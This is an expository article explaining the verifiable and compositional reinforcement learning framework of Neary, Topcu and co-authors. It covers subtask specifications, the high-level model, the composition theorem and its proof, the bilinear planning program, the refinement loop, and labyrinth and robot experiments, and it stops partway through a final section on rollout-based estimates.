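# Verifiable and compositional reinforcement learning systems: the framework of Ufuk Topcu and co-authors

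## The problem and the parts of the framework

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its environment changes and the agent receives a numerical reward. Over thousands or millions of steps, a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. The policy is now usually a neural network. Verifiable and compositional reinforcement learning divides a long task among several policies, sets a minimum probability of success for each, and calculates from those minimums how reliable the whole system will be.

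Cyrus Neary, Christos Verginis, Murat Cubuktepe and Ufuk Topcu introduced the framework in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, published in June 2022 in the proceedings of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS). Verginis was at Uppsala University in Sweden and the other three were at the University of Texas at Austin. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023), a longer version they wrote with Aryaman Singh Samyal, adds experiments and covers agents that observe only part of their surroundings. In December 2023, Neary, Ellis and colleagues moved from simulation to hardware in *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, using the framework to drive a Warthog, an unmanned ground robot.

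### Why divide a policy

The framework is intended for applications such as autonomous vehicles, manufacturing robots and power systems, where a machine has to meet strict requirements that someone else has set. Agents are usually trained end to end, with one policy learning the entire task. Neary and colleagues call this the monolithic approach and object that it leaves little to inspect. Many algorithms return only the policy and a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each situation. Suppose such a policy finishes its task in 90 trials out of 100 and the requirement is 95. The score alone does not show where the policy fails, and more training on the whole task may not fix the problem. Large observation and action spaces and complicated reward functions make checking harder still.

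Engineers in other fields have a standard answer to this, which is modularity. They split a system into components with well-defined interfaces, turn the requirement on the system into requirements on the components, and test each component by itself. If every component passes, the engineers can say something about the assembled system. The authors want the same for learned policies. Topcu made the general case in an October 2022 talk at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, *Autonomous systems in the intersection of formal methods, learning, and control*, arguing that the design and verification of autonomous systems need hybrid solutions from those three fields. (Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a stated requirement.)

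### The labyrinth

In the paper's running example, an agent starts in the top left corner of a labyrinth of connected rooms and has to reach a goal in the bottom left corner. Some rooms contain lava, and the agent fails the task if it touches any. The shortest route goes straight down through lava rooms, while a longer route avoids them. The task specification, meaning the requirement on the system as a whole, is that the agent reach the goal safely with probability at least 0.95. This minimum probability is 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability the designer will accept, here 0.05.

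The authors describe the labyrinth as a Markov decision process (MDP), which makes "probability of reaching the goal" a definite quantity. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a function P that gives, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. In the simpler of the paper's two labyrinths, a grid, a state is the agent's position and the direction it faces, and there are 1,600 states. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. Each action has a 10% chance of producing the result of a different action, so an agent walking beside lava can end up in it even when its policy chooses a safe action.

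A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, the starting state, the target set of states and the time limit determine the probability that the agent reaches the target in time. The framework verifies only probabilities of this kind.

An engineering requirement might be to visit one place, then another, and never enter a third. Topcu and co-authors point out that requirements like this, written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, can be translated into the form "reach this set with at least this probability". The translation enlarges each state so that it also records how much of the requirement the agent has already fulfilled.

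### Subsystems and what each must achieve

In the labyrinth the natural way to divide the task is by rooms. Twelve subsystems, labelled c₀ to c₁₁, each handle one crossing. A subsystem c has four parts:

- entry conditions I_c, the states from which it may start;
- exit conditions F_c, the states it has to reach;
- a time limit T_c, counted in steps;
- a policy π_c, which chooses the actions in between.

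The designer supplies the entry conditions, exit conditions and time limit before training, and reinforcement learning supplies the policy. A subsystem without its policy is called "partially instantiated". The entry and exit conditions might come from capabilities that engineers already have, from the designer's own plan, or from features of the environment such as doorways, but the framework does not discover them. The time limit is there so that the whole system finishes in finite time. A run of a subsystem ends when the agent reaches an exit condition or time runs out, whichever happens first.

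Write σ_c(s) for the probability that subsystem c, started in state s, reaches one of its exit conditions within its time limit. The subtask specification is then

```
σ_c(s) ≥ p_c   for every state s in I_c
```

where p_c is a number between 0 and 1. The words "for every" matter a good deal. Take a room that the agent can enter through either of two squares, and a policy that gets across with probability 0.99 from one square and 0.93 from the other. The average is 0.96, but the policy does not meet a specification of 0.95, since the worse entry decides. A subsystem has no control over where its predecessor leaves the agent, so its requirement has to hold wherever that turns out to be.

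Any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used for training, provided someone can check the resulting policy against its specification. The simplest proposed reward is 1 when the agent first reaches an exit condition and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward is then exactly σ_c(s), the probability that the specification concerns, so an algorithm that increases the expected reward also increases that probability.

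### When subsystems fit together

One subsystem can hand over to the next only if their exit and entry conditions match. Topcu and co-authors call a collection of subsystems composable if, for all i and j, the exit set F_ci of subsystem i lies either wholly inside the entry set I_cj of subsystem j (F_ci ⊆ I_cj) or wholly outside it (F_ci ∩ I_cj = ∅).

Suppose subsystem A crosses a room and finishes at a doorway two squares wide, where both squares count as exits. Subsystem B crosses the next room, but its designer allows it to start only from the left-hand square. This pair breaks the rule because A's exit set lies only partly inside B's entry set. If A leaves the agent on the right-hand square, B cannot start, even though A has met its specification. The designer can fix this by adding the right-hand square to B's entry conditions or by removing it from A's exit conditions. Either change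 makes one subsystem's task harder, because B must also succeed from the right-hand square or A must reach a smaller target.

In a composable collection this situation cannot arise. Whichever exit state the agent lands in, the same subsystems are available next.

### The high-level model

The authors next build a second, much smaller MDP, the high-level model, in which each step represents a complete run of a subsystem. Its states are groups of environment states. Two environment states belong to the same group if exactly the same subsystems can start from both and either both or neither are in the target set. In the grid labyrinth, this grouping reduces 1,600 states to about a dozen, most of which correspond to places where one crossing ends and another can begin.

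Two of the groups have special roles. The goal state consists of the environment states in the target set, and the failure state consists of all the states outside the target set from which no subsystem can start. The failure state therefore includes ordinary floor in the middle of a room. An agent crossing that floor has not failed, because the high-level model accounts only for how a run ends, not for where the agent is during it.

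The actions of the high-level model are the subsystems. Each subsystem c has one successor, written succ(c), which is the group that contains its exit states. Composability guarantees that there is only one such group. In the doorway example A's two exit squares would have fallen into different groups, and the model would have needed further numbers for how often the agent lands on each. With a single successor one number is enough:

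```
from a state where c is available, choosing c leads to
    succ(c)         with probability p_c
    failure state   with probability 1 − p_c
```

If a subsystem runs out of time, the whole attempt fails, even if the agent is unharmed and one step from the exit, and the model allows no second try. The model also assumes that at least one subsystem can start from the initial state and that at least one has the target set as its exit set. The exit set of every other subsystem lies outside the target, so finishing a subtask finishes the task only when the subsystem's exit set is the target set.

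The numbers p_c start out as unknowns, which makes the model a *parametric* MDP. Before training, p_c can be a requirement on a subsystem, chosen so that the whole system would meet its specification if every subsystem met its own. After training, p_c can be an estimate of what the subsystem achieves, taken from trial runs. Using the same parameter for both allows the framework to move back and forth between planning and training.

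Neary and colleagues acknowledge that a single p_c is a simplification. The true probability of success depends on the entry state, as it did for the room with two entry squares, while p_c is constant. Using a constant keeps the model small and simple enough for standard planning methods.

### Choosing which subsystem runs next

A meta-policy, written μ, decides the order in which the subsystems are used. In each high-level state, it selects one of the available subsystems (or, more generally, gives each of them a probability). The chosen subsystem's policy then controls the agent until it reaches an exit or runs out of time. If it reaches an exit, the meta-policy selects again from the new state, and this repeats until the agent arrives at the goal. In the labyrinth, the meta-policy chooses the rooms, and the subsystems' policies move the agent through them.

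The meta-policy depends only on the current group, not the exact state. This is useful in the 2023 extension, where an agent may have only camera-like images of its immediate surroundings. The agent can be unsure of its precise position and still know which subsystem it has just completed, and therefore which group it is in. This requires a mechanism that detects when the agent has reached an exit condition, which Neary and colleagues assume exists.

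Given a meta-policy, the probability of reaching the goal can be computed from the high-level model. Along a fixed route, it is the product of the subsystems' p_c values. The direct route through the lava rooms uses four subsystems, so if each had p_c = 0.98, the probability would be 0.98⁴, or about 0.92, short of 0.95. At 0.99 each, it would be about 0.96. Topcu and his co-authors prove that if every subsystem meets its specification, the real system reaches the goal with at least the probability computed from the model.

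### Earlier ways of dividing a task

Hierarchical reinforcement learning has split long tasks into shorter ones since the 1990s, and the 2023 extension takes its definition of a subsystem from that field, where it is called an "option". In the authors' view, those methods mostly aim for high discounted reward (reward that counts for less the later it arrives) and learn the meta-policy by trial and error too, usually without an explicit model of the upper level. Their own framework builds that model and uses it to calculate probabilities of success. They also distinguish their work from reward machines, which are finite-state machines that break a task into stages. A reward machine's state records progress through one particular task, while a state of the high-level model is a set of places in the environment and doesn't depend on the task, so a designer can reuse a trained subsystem for a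 different goal.

Researchers in formal methods had also verified systems component by component before 2022, but not in reinforcement learning, according to Topcu and his co-authors. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues have since used a similar two-level layout in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*. They start from a known map in which every point is a "room" with its own MDP, and derive the high-level controller from a logical formula over that map.

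## What is proved about the whole system

The main result of Neary and colleagues, Theorem 1, connects the high-level model to the environment in which the agent really acts. Suppose every subsystem meets its subtask specification. Then, whatever the meta-policy, the real system reaches the target with at least the probability computed from the high-level model. Write M for the environment, M̃ for the high-level model and ◇ for "eventually reaches":

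```
if     σ_c(s) ≥ p_c    for every subsystem c and every s in I_c
then   P_M(◇ target | μ, trained policies)  ≥  P_M̃(◇ goal state | μ)
```

The probability on the left depends on the neural networks and on the environment's transition function P, which is usually unknown in reinforcement learning, whereas the one on the right can be computed with a few multiplications.

The condition applies to every subsystem, but a subsystem that the meta-policy never selects can have p_c = 0, which any policy satisfies, even an untrained one.

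### The proof

The proof compares the two sides one path at a time. A path in the high-level model is a list of groups and subsystems, s̃₀ c₀ s̃₁ c₁ … s̃_m, that starts in the initial group and first reaches the goal at its end. At each stage, the meta-policy picks the subsystem with probability μ(s̃_i, c_i), and the subsystem succeeds with probability p_c. The product of these numbers is the probability of the path, and the right-hand side of the theorem is the sum of the probabilities of all such paths.

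One path in the model corresponds to many runs in the environment, because an agent can cross the same room in many ways. Neary and colleagues define the set of runs that use the same subsystems in the same order, with every handover in the matching group and every subsystem finishing within its time limit. They show that the total probability of these runs is at least the probability of the model path.

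They do this by induction on the number of handovers. At the start both probabilities are 1, since the agent is certainly in its initial state. Now assume the inequality holds up to some handover. The agent stands somewhere in the group s̃_l, and α(s) is the probability that it stands in state s. Its probability of getting through the next stage is

```
μ(s̃_l, c_l) · Σ_s α(s) · P(reach the next group in time, starting from s)
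```

The weights α(s) add up to 1, and each probability they multiply is at least p_c, so the weighted average is at least p_c even if α is unknown. The extra stage therefore multiplies the environment's side of the inequality by at least μ · p_c and the model's side by exactly μ · p_c, so the inequality still holds.

The last step is to add the probabilities of the sets. A run's sequence of subsystems and groups identifies the model path it came from, so the sets are disjoint and their probabilities add. Every run in the sets ends in the target, so the real probability of success is at least this sum, which is at least the sum of the probabilities of the model's paths.

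### Why the subtasks need not be independent

The probability that a whole chain of subsystems succeeds equals the probability that the first succeeds, times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Each p_c is a lower bound on one of these conditional probabilities, because it holds from every state in which the subsystem might start, whatever came before. The product of the p_c is therefore a lower bound on the chain's probability of success, even though crossing one room and crossing the next are not independent events, since the first crossing determines where the second starts.

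This relies on the state containing everything about the past that affects the future, as the definition of an MDP requires. If a robot's battery drains on the way, the state must include the battery level, and a later subsystem's entry conditions must include the low levels at which the robot might arrive.

In an invented example, a subsystem can start from state A or state B. It always succeeds from A and succeeds 80% of the time from B, so its average over the two is 0.9. The subsystem before it never fails but always leaves the agent at B. Using the average in the high-level model would give a success probability of 0.9 for the two subsystems together, but the true probability is 0.8. Setting p_c to 0.8, the success probability from the worse starting state, gives the right answer.

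A single bad entry state can make a subsystem's worst-case guarantee useless. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes a grid of nine rooms in which the starting region for one subtask contains a trap, a state from which the agent cannot recover. In Neary and colleagues' framework, a subsystem with a trap among its entry conditions could only meet p_c = 0, even if it always succeeded from the other states. Ambadkar and colleagues' procedure removes the starting states from which the agent failed. In Neary and colleagues' framework, the designer would have to do this by hand, and would also have to remove the trap from the exit conditions of any subsystem that leads there, or the collection would no longer be composable.

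The worst-case guarantee can also be far below the true probability of success. If the predecessor in the example always left the agent at A, the true probability would be 1, but the guarantee would still be 0.8. The gap grows as a route passes through more subsystems. If four subsystems in sequence each succeed with probability 0.96 from their worst entry and 0.99 from the entries where the agent usually arrives, the theorem guarantees only 0.96⁴, or about 0.85, while the probability in practice is about 0.99⁴, or 0.96.

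Later work treats entry states less pessimistically. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) also observe that the chance of moving from one region to another can depend strongly on where the agent starts. Their high-level model lets that chance depend on both the agent's current region and the previous one. It leaves out earlier regions because they matter much less and would make the model cumbersome. If one predecessor always exited at A and another always at B, a model of this kind could store a separate probability for each, 1 and 0.8. A designer using Neary and colleagues' framework could get the same result by defining two subsystems, one that starts only from A and one that starts only from B. That workaround fails if a single predecessor can exit at either, because its exit set would then lie only partly inside each entry set.

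Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) make a different assumption in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, an earlier version of their paper on maps of rooms. Each room has a fixed entrance distribution for each direction from which the agent can come in. The environment draws the agent's starting position in the new room from that distribution, whichever exit the agent used. If the draw were an even one between A and B, 0.9 would be the correct figure and the worst case would be unnecessary. But under this assumption, the way the agent leaves one room can't affect where it enters the next, whereas Theorem 1 allows this dependence.

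### Dividing a target of 0.95

The theorem also gives a way to divide the 0.95 target among the subsystems before training. Each subsystem needs a higher requirement than the whole task, because four subsystems that each succeed with probability 0.95 reach the goal with probability 0.95⁴, about 0.81. If the requirements are equal, each of four subsystems has to succeed with probability equal to the fourth root of 0.95, about 0.987, and each of five with the fifth root, about 0.990.

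| Subsystems in series | Whole system if each has 0.95 | Equal share needed for 0.95 | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.987 | 3.95 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.990 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.995 | 9.95 |

With four subsystems, each may fail about 13 times in 1,000 runs. With ten, each may fail only about 5 times.

In a labyrinth with several routes, the designer also has to decide which subsystems to use. Neary and colleagues answer both questions with one optimisation problem. Its unknowns are the requirements p_c and x(s̃, c), the expected number of times that subsystem c runs from high-level state s̃.

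```
minimise     Σ_c p_c

subject to   Σ_c x(s̃,c) = start(s̃) + Σ x(s̃',c') · p_c'
                 (right-hand sum over the pairs (s̃',c') that lead to s̃;
                  one equation for each s̃ except the goal and failure states)

             Σ x(s̃',c') · p_c' ≥ 1 − δ
                 (sum over the pairs that lead to the goal)

             x(s̃,c) ≥ 0   and   0 ≤ p_c ≤ 1
```

Here start(s̃) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others. The first constraint balances flows by requiring the expected number of runs that begin in a state to equal the expected number of arrivals there, plus one if the agent starts there. The second requires the expected number of arrivals at the goal, which is the probability of reaching it, to be at least 1 − δ.

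On a route of four subsystems with equal shares, the first runs once. Because each subsystem can fail, the second runs an expected 0.987 times, the third 0.975 times and the fourth 0.962 times. The flow into the goal is 0.962 × 0.987, or 0.95. The same solution gives the meta-policy. In each state, the probability of choosing a subsystem is its x divided by the total x of the subsystems available there.

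### What the objective leaves out

For a single route of n subsystems, the sum of the p_c is smallest when they are all equal, because among positive numbers with a fixed product, equal ones have the smallest sum (the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means). This smallest sum is about n − 0.05, as the last column of the table shows, and unused subsystems add nothing because their p_c is 0. Minimising the sum is therefore almost the same as choosing the route with the fewest subsystems.

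In the labyrinth, the direct route through the lava is the best choice because it has the lowest objective value, 3.95. It needs four subsystems. The detour needs five others and has a value of 4.95. If the meta-policy chose between the two routes at random, the value would be about 8.9, because all nine subsystems would need a high success rate.

Before training, this calculation does not account for how hard a room is to cross, so a room full of lava and an empty corridor each add one p_c to the sum with the same weight. The sum is also a poor measure of effort. Raising a requirement from 0.97 to 0.99 adds only 0.02 to it, but cuts the subsystem's allowed failure probability from 0.03 to 0.01. A designer who knew in advance that some rooms were dangerous could give their p_c a larger weight. Neary and colleagues instead weight all subsystems equally and use training to find out which ones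 are difficult, adding the measured success rates to the program as further constraints.

### Finding the best solution

The problem is called a bilinear program because its constraints contain products of two sets of unknowns, the x and the p_c, and are linear in either set when the other is fixed. If the p_c were known, finding the best meta-policy would be a linear program, which computers solve routinely.

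Such products make the problem non-convex, meaning that a point halfway between two valid solutions may not be valid. For example, x = 1, p = 0.25 and x = 0.25, p = 1 both satisfy the constraint x · p = 0.25, but their midpoint, x = p = 0.625, does not, because its product is about 0.39. A method that improves a solution in small steps can then get stuck at a local optimum, a solution better than those nearby but not the best overall.

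The labyrinth has a local optimum of this kind. Suppose a solver has chosen the detour, assigning a success probability of 0.990 to each of its five subsystems and 0 to each of the four on the direct route. Sending a little flow down the direct route gains nothing while its subsystems have success probabilities near 0, and raising those probabilities slightly only increases the sum. No small change helps, even though the sum would be 1.0 lower for the direct route.

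Cubuktepe and Topcu, two of the paper's authors, had already worked on a closely related problem. *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) looks for parameter values with which an MDP meets its specification under every possible policy, whereas the labyrinth needs only one good meta-policy. This synthesis problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The 2021 paper develops two methods that replace the non-convex problem with a series of easier convex ones. The methods handle hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters, but their solutions are only locally optimal.

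The labyrinth's high-level model has about a dozen states and twelve parameters, small enough for a global search. Neary and colleagues use the commercial solver Gurobi. They explain that it converts the bilinear program into an equivalent mixed-integer linear program and finds a global optimum by cutting planes and branch and bound. According to Gurobi's manual, the solver handles non-convex quadratic problems by translating them into bilinear form and then applying spatial branching.

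Spatial branching starts by replacing each product x · p with a new variable and a few linear inequalities that the true product always satisfies. The resulting linear program allows all the original solutions and others, so its minimum is never higher than the true one. If the new variable differs from the actual product, the solver splits the range of x or p in two, say p from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, and solves again with tighter inequalities in each half. Cutting planes are extra linear constraints that remove false solutions without removing true ones. The solver discards a region when the minimum there is no better than the best true solution found so far. When no region is left, that solution is the global optimum, up to numerical tolerance. Gurobi's *Non-Convex Quadratic Optimization* presents this as a major new feature of version 9.0 and notes that many non-linear solvers search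 only for local optima.

Theorem 1's guarantee holds for any values that satisfy the constraints, even if they aren't globally optimal. A designer who accepted the detour at the outset would therefore still have a valid plan, with one more subsystem to train. A global search matters more when no solution exists, because it can establish that there is none, whereas a local method's failure to find a solution doesn't rule one out.

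### Agents that see only part of their surroundings

The 2022 theorem assumes that the agent observes its state exactly. In the 2023 extension, Neary and colleagues model the environment as a partially observable MDP, which adds a set of possible observations and, for each state, the probability of each observation. A policy then chooses each action based on the history of observations and actions, since one observation may not reveal the agent's state. The extended theorem keeps the same requirement on every entry state and the same inequality.

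The proof carries over partly because each subsystem's policy receives only the observations and actions since that subsystem took over. Its probability of success from a given entry state is therefore the same whatever the agent did earlier. If the policy also used the history from previous rooms, that probability could vary with the route, and one number for each entry state would no longer be enough to describe it.

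Partial observation makes the premise harder to meet, however, because the requirement still applies to states, not to what the agent sees. If two doorways look identical to the camera but need different first moves, one policy has to succeed often enough from both without being able to tell them apart at the start.

The extension also assumes a mechanism that ends a subsystem's run when it first reaches an exit condition. An agent that observes its full state can check this directly. Otherwise, Neary and colleagues write, either the observations must be enough to recognise the exit or some external device must signal it. A signal that comes too early could start the next subsystem outside its entry conditions, where the theorem gives no bound. A missed signal could leave the current subsystem running until its time is up. Suppose, for example, that a detector never fires early but misses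 1 exit in 100, regardless of the state, and that every miss ends in failure. Four subsystems that would otherwise each succeed with probability 0.987 would then complete the whole task with probability of about 0.91 instead of 0.95.

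## What the simulations show when a subtask fails

Theorem 1 assumes that every subsystem meets its requirement, but nobody knows before training which subsystems can. Neary and colleagues therefore alternate between planning and training. After each block of training, they recompute the requirements based on what the subsystems have achieved, a step they call refinement.

### The refinement loop

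```
start with every estimated success rate σ̂_c at 0 and no caps
repeat until the predicted success of the whole system exceeds 1 − δ:
    1. solve for the p_c and a route; stop if no solution exists
    2. pick the subsystem with the largest gap p_c − σ̂_c
    3. train it for one more block of steps
    4. estimate its σ̂_c again from trial runs
    5. raise its lower bound:  p_c ≥ σ̂_c
    6. if its training budget is spent, add a cap:  p_c ≤ σ̂_c
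    7. find the best meta-policy for the current σ̂_c
       and predict the success of the whole system
```

Steps 1 and 7 both produce a meta-policy. The one from step 1 relies on success rates that the subsystems may not have reached yet, and it determines what to train. The one from step 7 uses only the rates estimated so far, and it determines whether training can stop.

Step 1 is the bilinear program with a new objective and new bounds. The objective becomes the sum of the gaps, Σ(p_c − σ̂_c), instead of the sum of the p_c. Only the new bounds can change the solution, because the σ̂_c are fixed when the solver runs, and subtracting them lowers every candidate's objective value by the same amount.

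The lower bounds keep the plan on a route that is already partly trained. Suppose the four subsystems on the lava route have each reached 0.95. Their total of 3.80 counts towards the sum whichever route the plan uses. Finishing the lava route would add about 0.15 to the sum, while switching to the untrained detour would add 4.95.

A cap can force the plan off that route. Ideally, the cap would apply once further training no longer helps, but this is hard to detect, so Neary and colleagues use a fixed training budget instead. When a subsystem has used up its budget, its cap equals its lower bound, so its gap is zero and the loop does not select it for training again.

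The loop ends when the predicted success rises above the target, or when the program in step 1 has no solution because the caps have ruled out every route. One of these must happen because the budgets are finite. With twelve subsystems and 500,000 steps for each, training can last at most 6 million steps.

If no solution exists, the designer can increase the training budget, divide the task into more subtasks or accept a lower target. Neary and colleagues advise the designer to "lower δ" for the last option, but this must be a slip, because the target is 1 − δ and lowering it means raising δ.

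### The lava room

Neary and colleagues first ran the loop on the grid labyrinth. They trained each policy, a small neural network, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Each subsystem had a budget of 500,000 training steps, enough for at most ten blocks of 50,000. After each block, they ran 300 trials from randomly chosen entry states and used the share that succeeded to estimate the subsystem's probability of success.

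They give the requirements at two points in one run, before and after the plan changed:

| Subsystems | Route | p_c at 600,000 steps | p_c at 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lava | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 4 | lava | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 5, 9 | lava | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 8, 10 | detour | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 11 | detour | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 2, 6, 7 | neither | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At 600,000 steps the plan was to take the lava route. The values of 1.00 for subsystems 5 and 9 are probably lower bounds, meaning that these two had hardly failed in their trial runs. Subsystems 0 and 4 then needed success rates whose product was 0.95. With equal shares, each needed the square root of 0.95, or 0.9747. The table rounds this to 0.97. (Taken literally, the rounded entries multiply to 0.94, which would miss the target.)

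Subsystem 4, which crosses the upper lava room, had used up its own training budget by about 800,000 steps of total training, with an estimated success rate of 0.88. With that subsystem capped at this rate, the lava route could not reach 0.95 even if the other three subsystems never failed. The solver switched to the detour and required a success rate of 0.990 from each of its five subsystems, which the table shows as 0.99.

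The entries for subsystems 0, 4, 5 and 9 at 1 million steps are lower bounds left over from training, not current requirements, because the system no longer uses their route. They put that route's probability of success at no less than 0.95 × 0.88, or about 0.84.

Neary and colleagues do not explain the 0.57 for subsystem 11. The plan was not using that subsystem at 600,000 steps, and they write that only the four subsystems on the lava route had been trained by then. The p_c of an unused subsystem can stay above zero only because of a lower bound, so perhaps the untrained policy of subsystem 11 happened to succeed in 57% of trial runs.

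Once the five subsystems on the detour had met their requirements, the predicted success of the whole system rose above 0.95 and the loop ended. During training, Neary and colleagues also measured how often the assembled system succeeded, and the model's predictions stayed close to the measurements. Subsystems 2, 6 and 7 received no training because no plan used them.

A complete run took roughly 1.5 million steps, or about 25 minutes on a laptop. More than half of those steps went into the lava route. A smaller step budget would have made the switch happen sooner, but it could also have capped a subsystem that was still improving.

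Neary and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds (different starting points for the random numbers used in training), and all ten runs met the target by 1.4 million steps. The runs differed widely between about 0.6 and 1.2 million steps into training, mostly because subsystem 4 learned to cross the lava room about 80% of the time in some runs and never learned to cross it in others. It used up its budget in every run, and the loop then moved on to other subsystems.

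### Camera images and a rolling ball

In the grid experiment, the agent knows its exact position. For the 2023 extension, Neary and colleagues repeated the experiment with an agent that receives only a 140-by-140-pixel colour image of its immediate surroundings. They replaced the small network with a convolutional one, a type suited to images, using a design that other researchers had developed for playing Atari games. The rest of the procedure stayed the same.

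Subsystem 4 did better this time, with an estimated success rate of 0.94, so the 10% chance that an action goes wrong cannot by itself explain the earlier 0.88. The model predicted 0.91 for the whole lava route, below the target of 0.95, and the loop again moved to the detour. The gap of four percentage points was much smaller than in the first experiment, and the decision depended on the estimates being accurate.

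In another version, the agent rolls a ball through the labyrinth by pushing it in any horizontal direction, and a physics simulator computes the motion. A state is the ball's position and velocity, so there are infinitely many states. To complete a subtask, the agent has to bring the ball within half a metre of a given point while it is moving no faster than half a metre per second.

A reward of 1 at the exit was too sparse for training here, so Neary and colleagues added a penalty at every step, proportional to the ball's distance from the exit. An agent could then reduce its total penalty by rolling into the lava and ending the attempt early, so they also added a penalty for touching lava. With these penalties, the expected reward no longer equals the probability of success, so rollouts are needed to check whether a subsystem with a high reward meets its specification.

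Each subsystem had a budget of 250,000 steps. The loop again began with the lava route and later switched to the detour. The loop needed no changes for the new dynamics because it uses only each subsystem's success rate and number of training steps.

### Comparison with a single policy

Neary and colleagues also trained a single policy on the whole task, using the same algorithm and settings. In the grid labyrinth it needed about 30 million steps to meet the target, while the divided system needed fewer than 2 million. In the rolling-ball version the single policy had still not met the target after more than 13 million steps. The divided system met it after 450,000. (They also put a complete training run at about 800,000 steps and do not explain the difference.)

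Topcu and his co-authors say that the comparison is not fair. The divided system starts with the entry and exit conditions of every subtask, which give it useful intermediate targets that the single policy lacks. The step counts also leave out the rollouts. At 300 rollouts per block, a run of 1.5 million steps includes about 9,000 rollouts.

The 2022 and 2023 papers do not compare the framework with another hierarchical method given the same list of doorways, which would have been a more informative test. Their results show that dividing the task well can greatly reduce training, but not how much of the reduction comes from the refinement loop and how much from the doorways.

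### Reusing subsystems in new labyrinths

To test how well subsystems trained for one task carry over to new ones, Neary and colleagues arranged the same six rooms into four different rolling-ball labyrinths, each with a target of 0.95. They gave each policy the ball's position relative to the entry point of its own subtask, so a policy that can cross a room in one labyrinth can cross the same room in another, wherever the room is.

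In the first labyrinth, the loop trained three subsystems, using 150,000 steps in total. In the second, it reused two of them and trained one new one. When Neary and colleagues ran the assembled system there, it succeeded as often as the model had predicted. The fourth labyrinth needed no training. Before the agent had taken a step there, the model produced a route made up entirely of subsystems from the earlier labyrinths and predicted that it would meet the target.

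The loop reuses so much because of the lower bounds. It carries each trained subsystem's bounds over to the new labyrinth, so using that subsystem again adds little or nothing to the sum, while an untrained subsystem adds its full requirement. The plan with the smallest sum is therefore usually the one that needs the fewest new subsystems.

This kind of prediction relies on each room behaving as it did when its policy was tested. In the Warthog experiments, Neary and colleagues put a barricade across the robot's planned path. That route would still have passed under the old success rates, so the team added the barricade to the simulator and estimated the rates again. One subtask's success rate had fallen to 0.0 and did not recover within its training budget. The framework capped that rate at 0.0 and found a new route around the other side of a building. The new route reused two trained policies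 and needed four new ones.

### Changing the subtasks themselves

The loop can change the required probabilities and the route, but not the subtasks. This was not enough on the Warthog's new route. The policies worked in simulation, but on the real robot one of them never turned to the heading its exit conditions required, probably because the simulator did not model turning on loose gravel accurately. The team changed the required headings by hand to make the turns gentler, then retrained that policy and its two neighbours, whose entry or exit conditions had also changed. After this, the robot completed the task consistently.

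Ambadkar and colleagues automate changes to the subtasks. Their procedure, AutoSpec, dates from December 2025, and they presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The user writes the task as a logical formula, such as "reach this region, then that one, and stay out of the lava". AutoSpec turns the formula into a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are subtasks. Where a policy succeeds too rarely on an edge, it tries four repairs in order:

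- shrink the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and add places where runs failed to the area to avoid;
- add a waypoint in the middle, based on the midpoints of successful runs;
- restrict the starting region to states from which the agent tends to succeed;
- go through another region that already leads to the target.

After each repair, AutoSpec trains a policy on the changed edge and keeps the first repair that raises the success rate above a threshold. Ambadkar and colleagues tested the repairs on small mazes, each built around one kind of failure. Excluding a trap from the goal region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%, and adding a waypoint to a long route raised it from 20% to 90%. In a maze of 100 rooms with a more complicated task, the rate rose from almost zero to about 60%.

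Both methods can route around a lava room, but AutoSpec does so only after three attempts to make the original crossing easier. Neary and colleagues leave the crossing as it is. Ambadkar and colleagues describe the 2022 framework as removing subtasks that cannot be fulfilled, which is slightly too strong, because Subsystem 4 stays in the high-level model with its 0.88 and a plan for a less demanding task could still use it. For instance, the lava route's 0.84 would meet a target of 0.80.

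The two methods also guarantee different things. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the repaired formula also satisfies the original one. Their theorem doesn't bound how often such runs occur, so the 60% in the large maze is consistent with it. In Neary and colleagues' framework, a system that could do no better than 60% would miss the 0.95 target, and the loop would end without a solution.

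AutoSpec's theorem also limits the changes AutoSpec can make. It may shrink a region the user has named but not move it, because a run that reached the new place might not satisfy the original formula. The Warthog team, by contrast, could change the headings along the way without changing the task, because they had chosen those headings themselves and the task was only to reach the final goal.

AutoSpec also needs successful runs to work out a repair. It had none for some edges when Ambadkar and colleagues paired it with LSTS, a learning algorithm that spreads its training over all the edges at once, because the agent never completed those edges. A cap requires no successes, as the barricade showed, but it helps only if the designer has already defined subtasks that provide another route.

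## What trial runs can certify and where the guarantee stops

The simulations used 300 rollouts as evidence that a subsystem met the condition of Theorem 1. Rollouts can support a claim about a probability but cannot prove it, and these measured a slightly different probability from the one in the theorem.

### An average in place of a minimum

The theorem requires the lowest success probability over all of a subsystem's entry states. Neary and colleagues write this as σ̄_c and say that its exact value cannot be known in practice, so they use the estimate σ̂_c.

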